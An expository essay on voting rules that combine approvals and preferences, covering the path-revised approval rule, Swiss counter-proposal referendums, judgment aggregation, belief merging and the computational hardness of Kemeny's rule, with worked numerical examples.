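In an example from *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic*, 26 voters rank three options and say which ones they approve of.

| Voters | Approved, best first | Disapproved, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | – |
| 4 | b, a, c | – |
| 8 | b | a, c |
| 9 | c | a, b |

Option a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 14 to 12 and c by 17 to 9. Option b beats c by 17 to 9, so there is no cycle. But 17 of the 26 voters disapprove of a, while majorities approve of b (17 voters) and c (18 voters).

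Every ballot respects one constraint: if x is good and y is not, then x is preferable to y. The majority opinions violate it, because they make c good and a not good, yet a preferable to c. As a clause, the constraint reads "x is not good, or y is good, or x is preferable to y", and it yields three inferences:

- If x is good and y is not, x is preferable to y.
- If y is good and x is preferable to y, x is good.
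- If x is not good and x is preferable to y, y is not good.

Several options may be good, or none. The group chooses the option whose goodness has the highest acceptability.

### Approval that travels along preferences

If some voters approve of y and some prefer x to y, the weakest-premise principle requires the support for "x is good" to be at least the size of the smaller group. A third option z may have raised the support for "y is good" in the same way, so approval can pass along a chain of preferences from z to y to x. Disapproval passes in the opposite direction, from an option to those ranked below it.

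The constraint can also raise the support for a preference, but this never changes the approvals. Any extra support for "x is preferable to y" comes partly from the belief that x is good, so it can't raise that belief further.

Let A(x) and D(x) be the numbers of voters who approve and disapprove of x, and let S(x, t) be the strength of the strongest path of preferences from x to t. A path from an option to itself has no links and sets no limit. The revised numbers are then

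A\*(x) = the maximum, over all options t, of the smaller of S(x, t) and A(t)

D\*(x) = the maximum, over all options t, of the smaller of D(t) and S(t, x)

and the acceptability of "x is good" is A\*(x) − D\*(x). For the 26 voters, this gives the following.

| | Approve / disapprove | Revised | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 / 17 | 17 / 17 | 0 |
| b | 17 / 9 | 17 / 14 | +3 |
| c | 18 / 8 | 18 / 17 | +1 |

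Approval of a rises to 17 because 17 voters prefer a to c and 18 approve of c. Disapproval of b rises to 14 because 17 voters disapprove of a and 14 prefer a to b. Disapproval of c rises to 17 because 17 voters disapprove of a and 17 prefer a to c. The group therefore chooses b, which is neither the Condorcet winner nor the most approved option.

That seems a sensible compromise, since b has only one approval fewer than c and beats c by 17 to 9. But the argument that rules out c is weaker than it looks from its number, because only eight voters both disapprove of a and prefer a to c, and they are the same eight who disapproved of c.

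If the voters express no preferences, all paths between different options have strength 0 and the revision changes nothing. The acceptability of x is then its approvals minus its disapprovals, a rule that Dan Felsenthal studied in 1989. It gives the same winner as approval voting if everyone who doesn't approve of an option counts as disapproving of it, or if nobody disapproves of any option. The rules can differ if some voters have no opinion. An option with 40 approvals and 35 disapprovals beats one with 30 approvals and 5 disapprovals under approval voting, but loses by 5 to 25 if disapprovals are subtracted.

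Approvals imply some preferences, since a voter who approves of x and disapproves of y must prefer x to y. Adding only these preferences doesn't change the result. Every voter who holds such a preference approves of x and disapproves of y, so a path that includes it can't be stronger than x's approvals or y's disapprovals. Only a voter's preferences among the options they approve of, or among those they disapprove of, can change the result.

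### The status quo as an option

*Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (Camps and colleagues, revised 2019) describes the rule differently, by adding a default option, which may be the status quo or an imaginary boundary between good and bad options. Approving of x means preferring it to the default. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) had suggested in 1873 that when a vote may end without an election, "no election" should be treated like the name of a candidate.

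The goodness constraint then becomes a case of transitivity: if x is preferable to the default and the default to y, x is preferable to y. Camps and colleagues impose transitivity on all the options, including the default, so A\*(x) is the strength of the strongest path from x to the default. The extra constraint doesn't change the approval figures, because a strongest path need not pass through the default before its end. It can be taken to consist of preferences between ordinary options followed by a single approval, as in the formula above.

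The path-revised approval choice is the option with the highest acceptability. If no option has positive acceptability, the default wins, whereas the earlier version chose the least bad option.

The Debian software project has included a default option in its votes since 1998, usually called "further discussion" or "none of the above". It uses the Schulze method, which compares every option with every other. The path-revised rule uses the same path strengths but compares each option only with the default. In one of the paper's examples, 100 members of an assembly vote on two proposals:

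- 25 approve of a and not b.
- 35 approve of both and prefer b.
- 40 approve of neither and prefer b.

Sixty members approve of a and 40 disapprove, while 35 approve of b and 65 disapprove. Seventy-five prefer b to a. Majorities therefore prefer a to the status quo, the status quo to b, and b to a. Disapproval of a rises from 40 to 65, because 65 members disapprove of b and 75 think a is worse than b. Approval of b rises from 35 to 60, because 60 members approve of a and 75 think b is better. Each proposal ends with 60 for and 65 against, so the status quo wins, as it does under the Schulze method when the status quo is included as an option.

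The 60 members who wanted *a* would have a grievance, since they could have had it if nobody had proposed *b*. But every outcome would have a majority against it, and the majority against the status quo is the smallest of the three.

### Swiss referendums

Swiss voters face the same kind of choice when parliament answers a popular initiative with a counter-proposal. The *Federal Act on Political Rights* prescribes three questions, asking whether the voter prefers the initiative to current law, whether the voter prefers the counter-proposal to current law, and which of the two should become law if both pass. Christoph Haab proposed this procedure in 1976, and Switzerland adopted it at the federal level in 1987. In the assembly of 100, the procedure would enact a, the only proposal with more approvals than disapprovals.

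The canton of Bern uses the same questions when citizens propose an alternative to a law passed by its parliament. On 28 November 2004 it voted on pay rises for state employees. Rises were automatic under the status quo, parliament wanted them to depend on performance, and a "people's amendment" would have split the money equally between the two systems. Majority preferences among the three options formed a cycle.

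| Majority preference | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's proposal over the status quo | 109,812 | 102,796 |
| Status quo over the people's amendment | 106,832 | 104,144 |
| People's amendment over parliament's proposal | 106,863 | 101,586 |

Parliament's proposal became law because only it had beaten the status quo. The path-revised rule gives the same result. Under it, parliament's proposal ends with 109,812 for and 106,832 against, a lead of 2,980, and the people's amendment with 106,863 for and 106,832 against, a lead of 31. The Schulze method would drop the smallest of the three majorities, the one for the status quo over the people's amendment, and rank the people's amendment first. Camps and colleagues state that parliament's proposal also comes first under that method, but in the official figures the people's amendment is ahead of it by the same 31 votes.

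*The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler 2009) explains the result better than the newspapers, which took it as a sign of confused voters. Majority preferences were transitive in 354 of the 389 municipalities but formed a cycle when all the votes were combined. The people's amendment lay halfway between the other two options, so the right-wing parties, who wanted performance pay, could be expected to rank it second. Instead they recommended ranking it last, below the automatic rises that they liked least. Bochsler thinks this was a tactic, and that the people's amendment would have been a Condorcet winner if a few thousand more of these parties' voters had ranked it second.

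The path-revised rule doesn't remove the temptation. Bochsler roughly estimates that 100,000 voters followed the right's recommendation. If all of them had ranked the compromise second, about 204,000 people would have approved of it, and it would have won easily under this rule too.

Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024), in *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, argue that the federal procedure invites the same tactical voting, and cite a 2010 vote on deporting foreign criminals as an example. They propose that the middle option, normally the counter-proposal, should win whenever there is a cycle. They prove that if everyone votes sincerely under this rule, no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. In Bern the middle option was the people's amendment. Such cases are rare. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026)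 reports that when Switzerland voted in March 2026 on guaranteeing the supply of cash, more than 73 percent backed the government's counter-proposal and 45.6 percent the initiative. Only the counter-proposal won a majority, so the third question had no effect.

### Worthy, or worthiest?

Condorcet came to doubt that a Condorcet winner should always be elected. In 1789 he wrote that ensuring the choice of "electing men who are worthy of holding office" usually matters more than a slim chance of finding the worthiest. In a later example with many candidates, five voters rank *a* first and *c* second, four rank *b* first and *c* second, and all nine think *c* worthy. Condorcet suggested that *c* may be a better choice than *a*, although a majority ranks *a* first. He also held that a proposition asserted by 15 people is more probable than its opposite asserted by 10, which comes close to treating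 vote shares as degrees of belief.

The 2019 paper gives a starker example, in which 500,001 of 1,000,001 voters approve of both a and b and prefer a, and the other 500,000 approve only of b. Everyone approves of b, while a bare majority approves of a and prefers it to b. The Swiss rules, the Schulze method and most others elect a. Under the path-revised rule, disapproval of b rises from 0 to 500,000, because that many voters disapprove of a and 500,001 rank a above b. As a result, b leads the default by 500,001 and a leads it by 1.

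Brams and Sanver designed two rules for ballots of this kind. Under preference approval voting, the most approved option wins if no more than one option has majority approval. If several do, the one that majorities prefer to each of the others wins, and if these options form a cycle, the most approved option in the cycle wins. Fallback voting requires voters to rank only the options they approve of. First places are counted, then second places are added, and so on, until some option reaches a majority. If several reach one at the same stage, the option with the most votes wins, and if none does, the most approved option wins.

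This is almost Condorcet's last method, which he published in 1789 and refined in 1793. Geneva adopted a version soon after he proposed it, James Bucklin introduced one in Grand Junction, Colorado, early in the twentieth century, and ballroom dancing judges have combined their rankings this way since the 1940s. In the case of the million voters, Condorcet's last method elects option a at the first stage, which goes against the view that led him to the method. His 1788 method fits that view better, because it elects the option on the most lists, provided that a majority lists it, and uses preferences only to break ties.

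| Rule | 26 voters | 100 members | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals minus disapprovals | c | a | b |
| Swiss rules | b | a | a |
| Schulze method with a default | b | status quo | a |
| Preference approval voting | b | a | a |
| Fallback voting | b | a | a |
| Path-revised approval choice | b | status quo | b |

Brams and Sanver accept that their rules can pass over a candidate everyone approves of. They argue that such a candidate may be popular only for being bland and inoffensive, while a majority's favourite is more likely to have a coherent point of view. In one of their examples, all seven voters approve of c, but preference approval voting elects a, the least approved of four candidates, because four voters rank a first.

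The disagreement is about what the vote is for. A party that wants a leader with a programme may reasonably prefer a. Condorcet's later view is more convincing for a judge or an auditor, whom nearly everyone has to be able to accept. Much of the force of the example with a million voters also comes from the tiny majority. Few people would object to electing a if 90 percent of voters approved of it and preferred it to b.

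### What the path-revised rule guarantees

Like the Schulze method, the path-revised rule is monotonic, so raising a winner on some ballots can't make it lose. This is difficult to prove because extra approval of x can pass along a path to a rival y that many voters prefer to x. Camps and colleagues show that this can't help y overtake x. Approval of x limits A\*(y) only when it is the weakest premise in y's best argument. A\*(y) then equals A(x), which is at most A\*(x). But y's path to x is stronger than A(x), so everything that supports x up to that level also supports y, and A\*(x) can't be higher than A\*(y). The two are therefore equal for as long as extra approval of x helps y, and the disapprovals, the other half of the comparison, haven't changed. Similar arguments cover the other ways of raising x.

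The 2019 paper proves three further properties. One is that, as vote shares change gradually, the winner can't switch from one option to another without a tie at the point of change. The Swiss rules and preference approval voting lack this property. In the million-voter example, b wins outright if exactly half the voters approve of a and rank it first, and a wins outright if slightly more than half do.

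The rule is also weakly consistent with unanimous preferences. If some voters prefer x to y and the rest rank them equally, y can win only if x wins too. This does not guarantee that y loses, which a group might want. If all voters approve of both a and b and prefer a to b, then a and b tie. Breaking the tie by preference would elect a, but then a single voter who disapproved of a and preferred b could make b win outright.

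The third property is a version of Condorcet's later view. If x wins with positive acceptability and y does not win, then the group is more confident that x is preferable to the default than that y is preferable to x. Confidence here means the difference in strength between the strongest paths in the two directions.

To prove it, let 0 be the default and let paths pass through it. Suppose y's lead over x, S(y, x) − S(x, y), were at least as large as x's lead over the default. Both leads would then be positive, and there are two cases.

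- Suppose S(x, 0) is at least S(y, x). A path from y through x shows that S(y, 0) is also at least S(y, x). Since y's lead over the default is smaller than x's, it is also smaller than y's lead over x, so S(0, y) must exceed S(x, y). But a path can run from x through the default to y, so S(x, y) must be at least S(x, 0), and hence at least S(y, x). This contradicts y's lead over x.
- Suppose S(x, 0) is less than S(y, x). The same path from y through x shows that S(y, 0) is at least S(x, 0). Since y's lead over the default is nevertheless smaller, S(0, y) must exceed S(0, x). A path can run from the default through y to x, so S(0, x) must be at least S(y, x), and hence greater than S(x, 0). This contradicts x's lead over the default.

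In Bern, for example, the group's confidence in parliament's proposal was 2,980, and its confidence that the people's amendment was better was 31.

### Doubts about approvals and about the revision

All these rules depend on where voters draw the line between good and bad options. Slides for Stanford's *Voting Theory and Fair Division* quote the view that approval "is not a strategic action but has an intrinsic meaning". Brams and Sanver show why voters might treat it as strategic. Of seven voters, three approve of a and b but prefer a, two approve only of c, and two approve of d and b but prefer d. Both of Brams and Sanver's rules elect b, the only option that a majority approves of. If the first three voters withdraw their approval of b, no option has a majority and a wins with three approvals.

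Even sincere approvals may be unstable. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) examines voters whose approvals depend on the order in which they look at the options, so the same preferences can produce different ballots and winners. If this is common, it is a reason to let preferences correct approvals, as the path-revised rule does. However, a rule that starts from unreliable approvals can't fully avoid the problem.

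Plain approval voting can also elect a candidate whom nobody in a large group approves of. Suppose there are many candidates and just under two thirds of the voters each approve of half of them, spreading their approvals evenly over all except a. Just under a third of the electorate then approves of each of those candidates. If the other voters all approve of a, then a wins. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) proves the general limit. If each member of a group approves of at least a share s of the candidates, the group must make up about 1/(1 + s) of the electorate for approval voting to guarantee that at least one member approves of the winner.

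Later work on Brams and Sanver's rules has mostly compared their formal properties. Kamwa (2023), in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*, finds that the two rules satisfy and fail the same criteria. Unlike approval voting, both always elect an option that more than half of the voters rank first, and neither elects an option when everyone prefers some other one to it. For preference approval voting, the second result depends on how ties are treated. Suppose three voters approve of all four options, and their rankings are (x, y, z, t), (t, x, y, z) and (z, t, x, y). All four options are in a cycle and have equal approval, so y ties for first place although everyone prefers x to y. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) studies ways of tampering with an election, such as adding or removing candidates. It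 notes that fallback voting becomes Bucklin's rule when every voter approves of every candidate, so any example that distinguishes two kinds of tampering under Bucklin's rule also does so under fallback voting.

Like the Schulze method, the path-revised rule can rely on a premise that the group ends up rejecting. In another example from *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic*, 13 voters vote as follows.

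| Voters | Approved, best first | Disapproved, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | b, c |
| 4 | b, c | a |
| 3 | c | a, b |
| 1 | a, c | b |

Before the revision, only c has more approvals than disapprovals, by 8 to 5, and a majority prefers c to a. Yet after the revision, a wins with an acceptability of +1, while b and c have −1 each. Approval of a rises from 6 to 8 because nine voters prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c, and eight approve of c, even though the group finally decides that c is not good.

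The 2019 paper gives a 25-voter example in which its rule differs from both approval voting and the Schulze method. Nine voters approve of a, b, c and d, in that order of preference, and one approves of b, a, c and d. Five approve of a and d, prefer a to d, and disapprove of b and c. One approves only of d and disapproves of the rest. The other nine list only c, which counts as approving of c and preferring it to the others. Option a is the Condorcet winner. Sixteen voters approve of d and none disapprove, while 19 approve of c and six disapprove. The path-revised rule chooses c, with a lead of 13 over the default.

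It raises disapproval of d from 0 to 6 because six voters disapprove of c and 19 prefer c to d, and so it passes over d. But those six voters all approve of d. If the aim is to be sure of a worthy choice, an option that nobody disapproves of seems better than one that six people disapprove of.

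## Other rules that treat aggregation as a change of belief

Camps and colleagues describe their procedure as a revision of degrees of belief. In philosophy and computer science, "belief revision" usually means an older theory, AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985. It concerns one person who learns something that conflicts with their beliefs. Several rules for combining votes apply the same idea to a group.

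### Standard belief revision

Suppose Ana believes that her neighbour is a nurse and that every nurse in town works at the hospital. She then learns that he doesn't work there. Under the AGM theory, she should accept the new information, make her beliefs consistent, and keep as many of her old beliefs as she can. She must therefore give up one of the two beliefs but not both. Logic doesn't determine which, so the theory assumes she would rather lose some beliefs than others. Equivalently, she ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility, and after the news she believes whatever holds in all the most plausible states that fit it.

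In the procedure of Camps and colleagues, the constraints hold from the beginning rather than arriving as new information, and the votes have to fit them. The procedure keeps every opinion but raises the support for the other side of the question until the result of comparing the two sides changes. It needs no separate ranking of which opinions to give up first, because the vote counts provide one.

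Under the AGM theory, people should also keep all their old beliefs if the new information is compatible with them. The procedure likewise keeps all the majority's opinions if they are compatible with the new information and more than half of all voters back each one. It may not do so if many voters abstain, as in the court with many blank answers.

A group may need both kinds of revision. In the larger court, the act (p), the intention (q) and guilt (t) have supports of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the procedure accepts p and rejects the other two. Suppose new evidence proves that the accused did not carry out the act. If the court changes its decisions as little as possible, it drops p and still rejects q. But if the judges each change their opinions as little as possible and the court votes again, it accepts q, because the 30 percent who thought the accused guilty now believe only q and form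 a majority with the 25 percent who already did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List (2024) call a rule dynamically rational if revising the group's judgments in light of new information gives the same result as aggregating the members' revised judgments, and they prove an impossibility theorem about such rules. A group that learns something new should go back to its members' opinions, because its earlier decisions don't record how close the votes were.

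### Repairing the majority's answers

The AGM theory applies to a vote if the majority's answers are the old beliefs and the constraints are the new information. The larger court then starts with p, q and not-t, and learns the law, which forbids that combination. Changing any one of the three answers is enough to satisfy the law, so there are three equally good ways to do it. This is the Slater rule, which keeps as many majority opinions as possible. It ignores the sizes of the majorities. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, compare it with rules that use them, including these two:

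- The ranked agenda rule goes through all the propositions and negations from the most supported to the least, and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted.
- The median rule chooses the consistent set of answers with the greatest total support. This is also the set that disagrees least with the ballots, counting every answer on every ballot.

The law allows the larger court four sets of answers.

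| Answers | Majority opinions kept | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, t | 2 | 1.55 |
| p, not-q, not-t | 2 | 1.85 |
| not-p, q, not-t | 2 | 1.55 |
| not-p, not-q, not-t | 1 | 1.45 |

The Slater rule leaves a tie between the first three. The median rule chooses p, not-q and not-t. The ranked agenda rule does too, since it accepts p and not-t at 0.70 and then has to reject q. The max-min procedure of Camps and colleagues makes the same decisions. In this kind of court, the last three rules always agree, apart from ties, because dropping any one of the conflicting opinions restores consistency and all three rules drop the weakest.

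The Young rule leaves out the smallest number of voters needed to make the majority opinions consistent, instead of changing the answers. If the larger court has twenty judges, leaving out two who believe q is enough. The rest are then evenly split on q, and their majorities for p and not-t imply not-q.

The rules differ when one opinion conflicts with several others. Suppose a school is voting on whether to move to a new building, install a kitchen there, serve hot lunches and hold cookery classes. Its present building has a kitchen. The school will install a new one only if it moves, and if it moves, it can offer lunches or classes only if it installs one. The votes follow the pattern of an example from Lang and colleagues.

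| Voters | Move | New kitchen | Lunches | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |
| In favour | 13 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Majorities support moving, lunches and classes, and oppose a new kitchen. The ranked agenda rule accepts the move (13 votes) and then no kitchen (11), so it has to reject lunches and classes. The max-min procedure gives the same result, because it raises support for the kitchen only to 10, below the opposition of 11, and raises opposition to lunches and to classes to 11, above the support of 10. The median rule accepts all four proposals, which have a total support of 39, compared with 38 for moving and rejecting the rest. The Slater rule leaves a tie between accepting everything and staying put with lunches and classes but no new kitchen, since each overturns only one majority.

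The median rule accepts the kitchen because two proposals depend on it. Without the vote on cookery classes, it would reject the kitchen and the lunches, by 31 to 29. But the ten people who want lunches are the same ten who want classes, so the rule counts their wish for a kitchen twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Duddy and Piggins, who propose measuring disagreement by the number of logically coherent changes that separate two sets of answers. The median rule's result has some merit here, since rejecting the kitchen disappoints majorities on two matters. But a group that uses the rule should be careful about who writes the list of questions.

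Each rule becomes a voting method when the questions are preferences between options. Lang and colleagues consider two constraints: that the preferences form a ranking, and that some option beats all the others. The table gives the resulting methods for an odd number of voters who each rank all the options.

| Rule | Preferences must form a ranking | Some option must beat all others |
|---|---|---|
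| Slater | fewest majorities overridden | Copeland's rule: fewest defeats |
| Ranked agenda | ranked pairs | maximin |
| Median | Kemeny's rule | smallest total margin of defeat |
| Max-min procedure | Schulze method | minimax, which here equals maximin |

In the nine-voter election that maximin got wrong, option d lost to each of the others by 5 to 4, while a, b and c each lost once, by 6 to 3. With the second constraint, the Slater rule leaves a, b and c tied, and the ranked agenda rule elects d. The median rule leaves all four tied, because the margins of each option's defeats add up to 3.

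### Are the best supported answers the true ones?

In *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014) study rules that use only the number of votes for each answer and the logical links between the questions. Besides the median rule, these include leximax, which compares two sets of answers by their best supported members first, and leximin, which starts with the worst supported. If nobody abstains, leximax and leximin always agree, because the votes for an answer and its negation add up to the whole electorate, so rejecting an answer with many votes is the same as accepting its negation with few.

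The median rule can overturn a unanimous opinion. In an example from Everaere and colleagues, three people all accept a proposition a. They also judge four groups of three proposals, and accepting a rules out adopting all three proposals in any one group. In every group, each person rejects a different proposal and accepts the other two. If the group of people keeps a, it must give up one proposal in each of the four groups, and the total support is 23. If it rejects a and adopts all twelve proposals, the total is 24, so the median rule rejects a. The Slater rule does too. The ranked agenda rule accepts a because it processes unanimous opinions first, and these cannot contradict one another. The max-min procedure also accepts a, since the belief against a rises only to 2/3, however many groups of proposals there are.

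One argument for the median rule assumes that the questions have true answers. Suppose every judge answers every question correctly with the same probability, above one half, and errors are independent. Everaere and colleagues prove that the median rule then chooses the set of answers that would make the actual votes most likely. Each vote that agrees with a set multiplies its likelihood by the judges' accuracy, and each vote that disagrees multiplies it by 1 minus their accuracy, so only the number of agreeing votes matters. Suppose the twenty judges of the larger court are each right 60 percent of the time. Of their 60 votes, 37 agree with p, not-q and not-t, and 31 agree with a conviction. The votes are therefore (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11, times as likely if the man lacked the intention as if he is guilty.

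But judges who respect the law do not make independent errors on the verdict. Suppose they judge the act and the intention independently and derive the verdict from the law, so that only the 40 votes on p and q are informative. Of these, 25 agree with a conviction and 23 with an acquittal for lack of intention, so the votes are 2.25 times as likely if the man is guilty as if he lacked intention. The opposite verdict is now better supported, although the votes and the judges' accuracy are the same. Everaere and colleagues call the independence of the questions the most debatable of their assumptions. Without it, they let a group choose according to its priorities, which may be to include the best supported answers, to avoid the worst supported, or to satisfy as many majorities as possible.

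### What maxima and minima cannot do

No choice of constraints turns the max-min procedure into Kemeny's rule. With a margin of zero, the procedure's decisions depend only on how the original degrees rank by size, while Kemeny's rule adds up margins. The majority margins below are for two example elections with four options. By a theorem of McGarvey and Debord, each set of margins arises from some electorate.

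| Majority preference | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| z over x | 3 | 3 |
| w over x | 3 | 3 |
| x over y | 5 | 7 |
| y over z, y over w, z over w | 9 each | 9 each |

The order of the margins is the same in both elections, so under any constraints the procedure makes the same decisions in both. With transitivity as the constraint, it ranks the options x, y, z, w. Kemeny's rule has to override either the preference for x over y or the preferences for z and w over x, and it chooses whichever has the smaller total margin. The margins for z and w over x add up to 6. In the first election the margin for x over y is 5, so Kemeny's rule overrides that preference and ranks y first. In the second the margin is 7, so it overrides the other two and ranks x first.

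A group that chooses the option with the highest acceptability has slightly more freedom, because it compares differences between degrees. Every revised degree equals one of the original degrees, so an acceptability is the difference between two original degrees. Comparing two acceptabilities therefore involves at most four. This was enough for one version of prominence to match the Borda count with three options, where the comparison of x with y depends on three pairs of options. With four options it depends on five pairs, namely x with y and each of them with each of the other two. The comparison of acceptabilities leaves out at least one of these pairs. If x and y have nearly equal Borda scores, a small change in that pair can reverse which score is higher without changing the order of the degrees, and therefore without changing which option has the higher acceptability. The same limit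 applies to Kemeny's rule when there are enough options.

Dietrich proposed extending the Borda count to other questions by giving each answer on a ballot a score equal to the number of answers the voter would have to change to give it up consistently. Lang and colleagues call this reversal scoring. A judge who believes only in the act can drop that belief without changing anything else, so it scores 1. The same judge could not drop the opinion that the man is not guilty without also accepting the intention, so that opinion scores 2. In the larger court the scores of p, not-q and not-t add up to 66 for every twenty judges, and no other permitted set exceeds 57, so this rule agrees with the others. But it does not always respect consistent majority opinions, or even unanimous ones.

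### The price of adding up

Unlike the Schulze method, Kemeny's rule is hard to compute. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding its ranking is NP-complete for four voters, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have none. They asked whether the problem is also hard for three voters, and Peters (2026) proves in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that it is. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's own ranking is optimal.

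The proof translates a known hard problem, Max Cut, into an election. Max Cut asks how to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Each point becomes six candidates, A to F. Majorities prefer them in alphabetical order, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. The rankings ABCDEF and DAEBFC, which represent the two sides, each override three majorities, the fewest possible. Peters replaces each candidate with a very large number of copies, so that departing from this pattern would override too many majorities. Each link adds two more candidates, which fit into the ranking with fewer majorities overridden if the ends of the link are on different sides. The total number of majorities that the best ranking overrides therefore determines the largest number of links that can run between the sides.

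GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the reduction for three voters in July 2026, after about four hours of work. Peters then simplified it with the help of other models, and there is also a version for the proof checker Lean.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, reached the same result independently. In his hard elections, every pair of options splits the voters 2 to 1. Overriding any majority therefore carries the same penalty, so Kemeny's rule and the Slater rule coincide, and both are hard to compute. He also shows that if more than two thirds of the voters support every majority preference, the majority preferences form a ranking, and that ranking is the only best one. Two such majorities, for a over b and for b over c, share more than a third of the voters, who must prefer a to c, so fewer than two thirds can prefer c to a. If majorities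 of exactly two thirds are allowed, the problem is hard.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends List's result on consistent majorities from yes-or-no opinions to propositions that members may hold to a degree. A group with an odd number of members takes the median value for each proposition separately. The result is consistent if the members can be ordered so that, for each proposition, the values either never rise or never fall along the order.

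These results matter little for ordinary elections, because a computer can check all 3,628,800 rankings of ten options one by one. They matter for long lists, as in combining the results of several search engines. For such cases, *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) develops rules that use the sizes of majorities to shrink the search. The max-min procedure can also take a lot of computation, because with other constraints the list of prime clauses may be extremely long.

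### Merging beliefs without a list of questions

Computer scientists face a similar problem when several databases or experts contradict one another. In belief merging, the members of the group don't answer set questions. Each has a body of beliefs, which may leave many things open, and the constraints state what the merged beliefs must respect. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed postulates for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In plain terms, they are:

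- The result satisfies the constraints, and it is consistent if they are.
- If all the members' beliefs are compatible with one another and with the constraints, the result is all of them together.
- Rewording the beliefs or constraints without changing their meaning doesn't change the result.
- A merger of two people's beliefs favours neither. If the result is compatible with one person's beliefs, it is compatible with the other's.
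- If two groups reach compatible results, a merger of all their members' beliefs gives exactly what both results assert.
- If the constraints become stricter, but still allow some of the outcomes that the group had selected, it now selects exactly those.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that a method satisfies the postulates if and only if it works by ranking the possible states of the world. The ranking depends on the members' beliefs but not on the constraints, and the result consists of the highest-ranked states that the constraints allow. One can recover the ranking from the method by imposing constraints that each allow only two states and seeing which the method selects. The last postulate ensures that these comparisons are consistent with one another, and the others govern how the rankings for different groups are related. The AGM theory has the same structure, with one person's ranking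 in place of the group's.

A common way to rank the states is to count the points on which each person's beliefs differ from a state and add up the counts. If every member has an opinion on everything, this is the median rule. Another way is to look first at the person who disagrees most. The encyclopedia gives the example of three friends choosing presents for an acquaintance. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Adding up the differences leads to both presents, while looking first at the friend who disagrees most leads to only one.

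The max-min procedure does not fit this scheme, because it has no fixed ranking of outcomes. Suppose the larger court also votes on whether to refer the case to a higher court, with 48 percent in favour and 52 percent against. It rejects the referral, as well as the claims that the man intended the act and that he is guilty. Somebody then points out a rule that the case must go to a higher court if the man intended the act. The court's decisions already satisfy this rule, so under the last postulate they should stand, and under the median rule they do. Under the max-min procedure, however, the 55 percent who believe he intended the act now count as support for the referral, which passes by 0.55 to 0.52 because of a belief that the court rejects. This can happen only if some judges voted for the intention and against the referral, but such votes are likely when a group discovers a constraint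 after voting.

Merging beliefs and voting on questions can also give opposite answers. In *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015) compare merging the members' beliefs and reading the group's answer off the result with asking each member the question and combining the replies. In a concrete version of one of their abstract examples, five witnesses describe a vehicle. Two saw a red van, and the other three saw a red car, a blue van and a blue car. Asked whether it was a red van, three of the five say no. But three say it was red and three say it was a van, so a red van has the smallest total difference from their descriptions, and merging selects it. They prove that every merging method based on the usual kinds of distance can conflict in this way with every voting rule that respects consistent majorities, provided that the merging method always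 counts a person's greater disagreement against an outcome.

Some merging methods contradict unanimous answers. For example, one person believes that neither of two proposals will pass, and two believe that both will. All three agree that the proposals will either both pass or both fail. One method counts the proposals on which each person differs from a possible outcome, squares each count so that large disagreements weigh more, and selects the outcome with the lowest sum. The sum is 4 if both pass, 8 if neither passes, and 3 for each outcome in which exactly one passes. The merged belief is then that exactly one proposal will pass.

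The two routes agree if there is a separate question for each possible state of the world. Each member's beliefs can then be recovered from their answers, so every merging method corresponds to exactly one way of combining answers. Most of the postulates become familiar conditions on voting rules. For example, the postulate about rewording becomes the condition that it doesn't matter who holds which opinions. This agreement has limited practical use, because ten yes-or-no matters have 1,024 possible states and few groups would vote on that many questions. In the vehicle example, separate majority votes on the four descriptions would reject all of them.

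### Keeping a record of the conflict

All these rules leave the group's disagreements out of the final result, whereas Maynard-Reid and Lehmann keep them in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*. A version of the paper appeared in 2003 under the first author's later surname, Maynard-Zhang. They consider sources that judge which of two states of the world is more likely. In Arrow's framework, a group that doesn't rank one option above another treats them as equal, whether its members are indifferent or divided. The difference matters when the group hears another opinion. If nobody minds which of two films to watch, a passer-by's recommendation can decide the matter, but if the group is divided, the same recommendation should carry less weight.

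They therefore let the group say both that x is more likely than y and that y is more likely than x, which means its beliefs conflict. If it says neither, it has no view. To combine equally reliable sources, the group accepts every claim that any source makes and everything that follows by transitivity. This sorts the states into ranked classes, and the states within each class are either all tied or all in conflict. The method is the path rule for rankings without the strengths, so the group places x above y if any path leads from x to y, however few people support its links. In the fifteen-voter election, each option would be in conflict with the others.

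Maynard-Reid and Lehmann show that their method satisfies modified versions of all Arrow's conditions. The group's opinion on two states depends only on the sources' opinions about those two, unless other states have drawn them into a conflict, and no source always gets its way unopposed. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) attributes the escape from Arrow's theorem to the weaker independence condition, because the theorem would still apply if only the form of the group's opinion changed.

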